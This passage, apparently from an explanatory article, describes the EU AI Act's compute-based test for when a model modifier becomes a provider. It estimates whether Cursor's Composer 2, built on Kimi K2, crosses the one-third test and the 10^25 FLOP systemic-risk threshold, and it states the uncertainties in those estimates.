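European law asks a different question: at what point does an adapted model become the adapter's own responsibility? The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider too. The test compares two amounts of compute:

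compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²³ FLOP, its rough threshold for a general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for the most powerful models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it has to document its own data and training, not the supplier's.

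Most small actors will never come near the limit. The legal charity that trains an 8-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of case law spends about $1,100. If the supplier pretrained that model on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the charity would have to spend about $540,000 on chip time to reach it. If the developer discloses too little to allow an estimate, the limit falls to a third of 10²³ FLOP, which costs only about $75,000, so a mid-sized project that starts from such a model could cross it.

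The base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model, or about nine times the limit. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's training used 17 times the limit.

Cursor may have reached a higher tier of the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires risk assessments and incident reports for such models. Kimi K2's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was a quarter of the total for Composer 2, the total was about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold.

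These results are rough. Cursor gave its shares in public remarks without explaining how it calculated them, and the Commission's method counts compute that a company might leave out, such as that used to generate synthetic data. The estimate for the base omits whatever compute Moonshot added to turn K2 into K2.5. Cursor could argue that a model trained for programming isn't general-purpose, though Composer is built on a general-purpose model and still writes ordinary text. The guidelines set out the Commission's reading of the Act, and a court could read it differently. These doubts probably don't matter for the one-third test, because the ratio of Cursor's compute to the base model's would have to be wrong by a factor of nine to bring Composer 2 under the limit. They matter a great deal for the 10²⁵ threshold, which the estimate exceeds by only a fifth.
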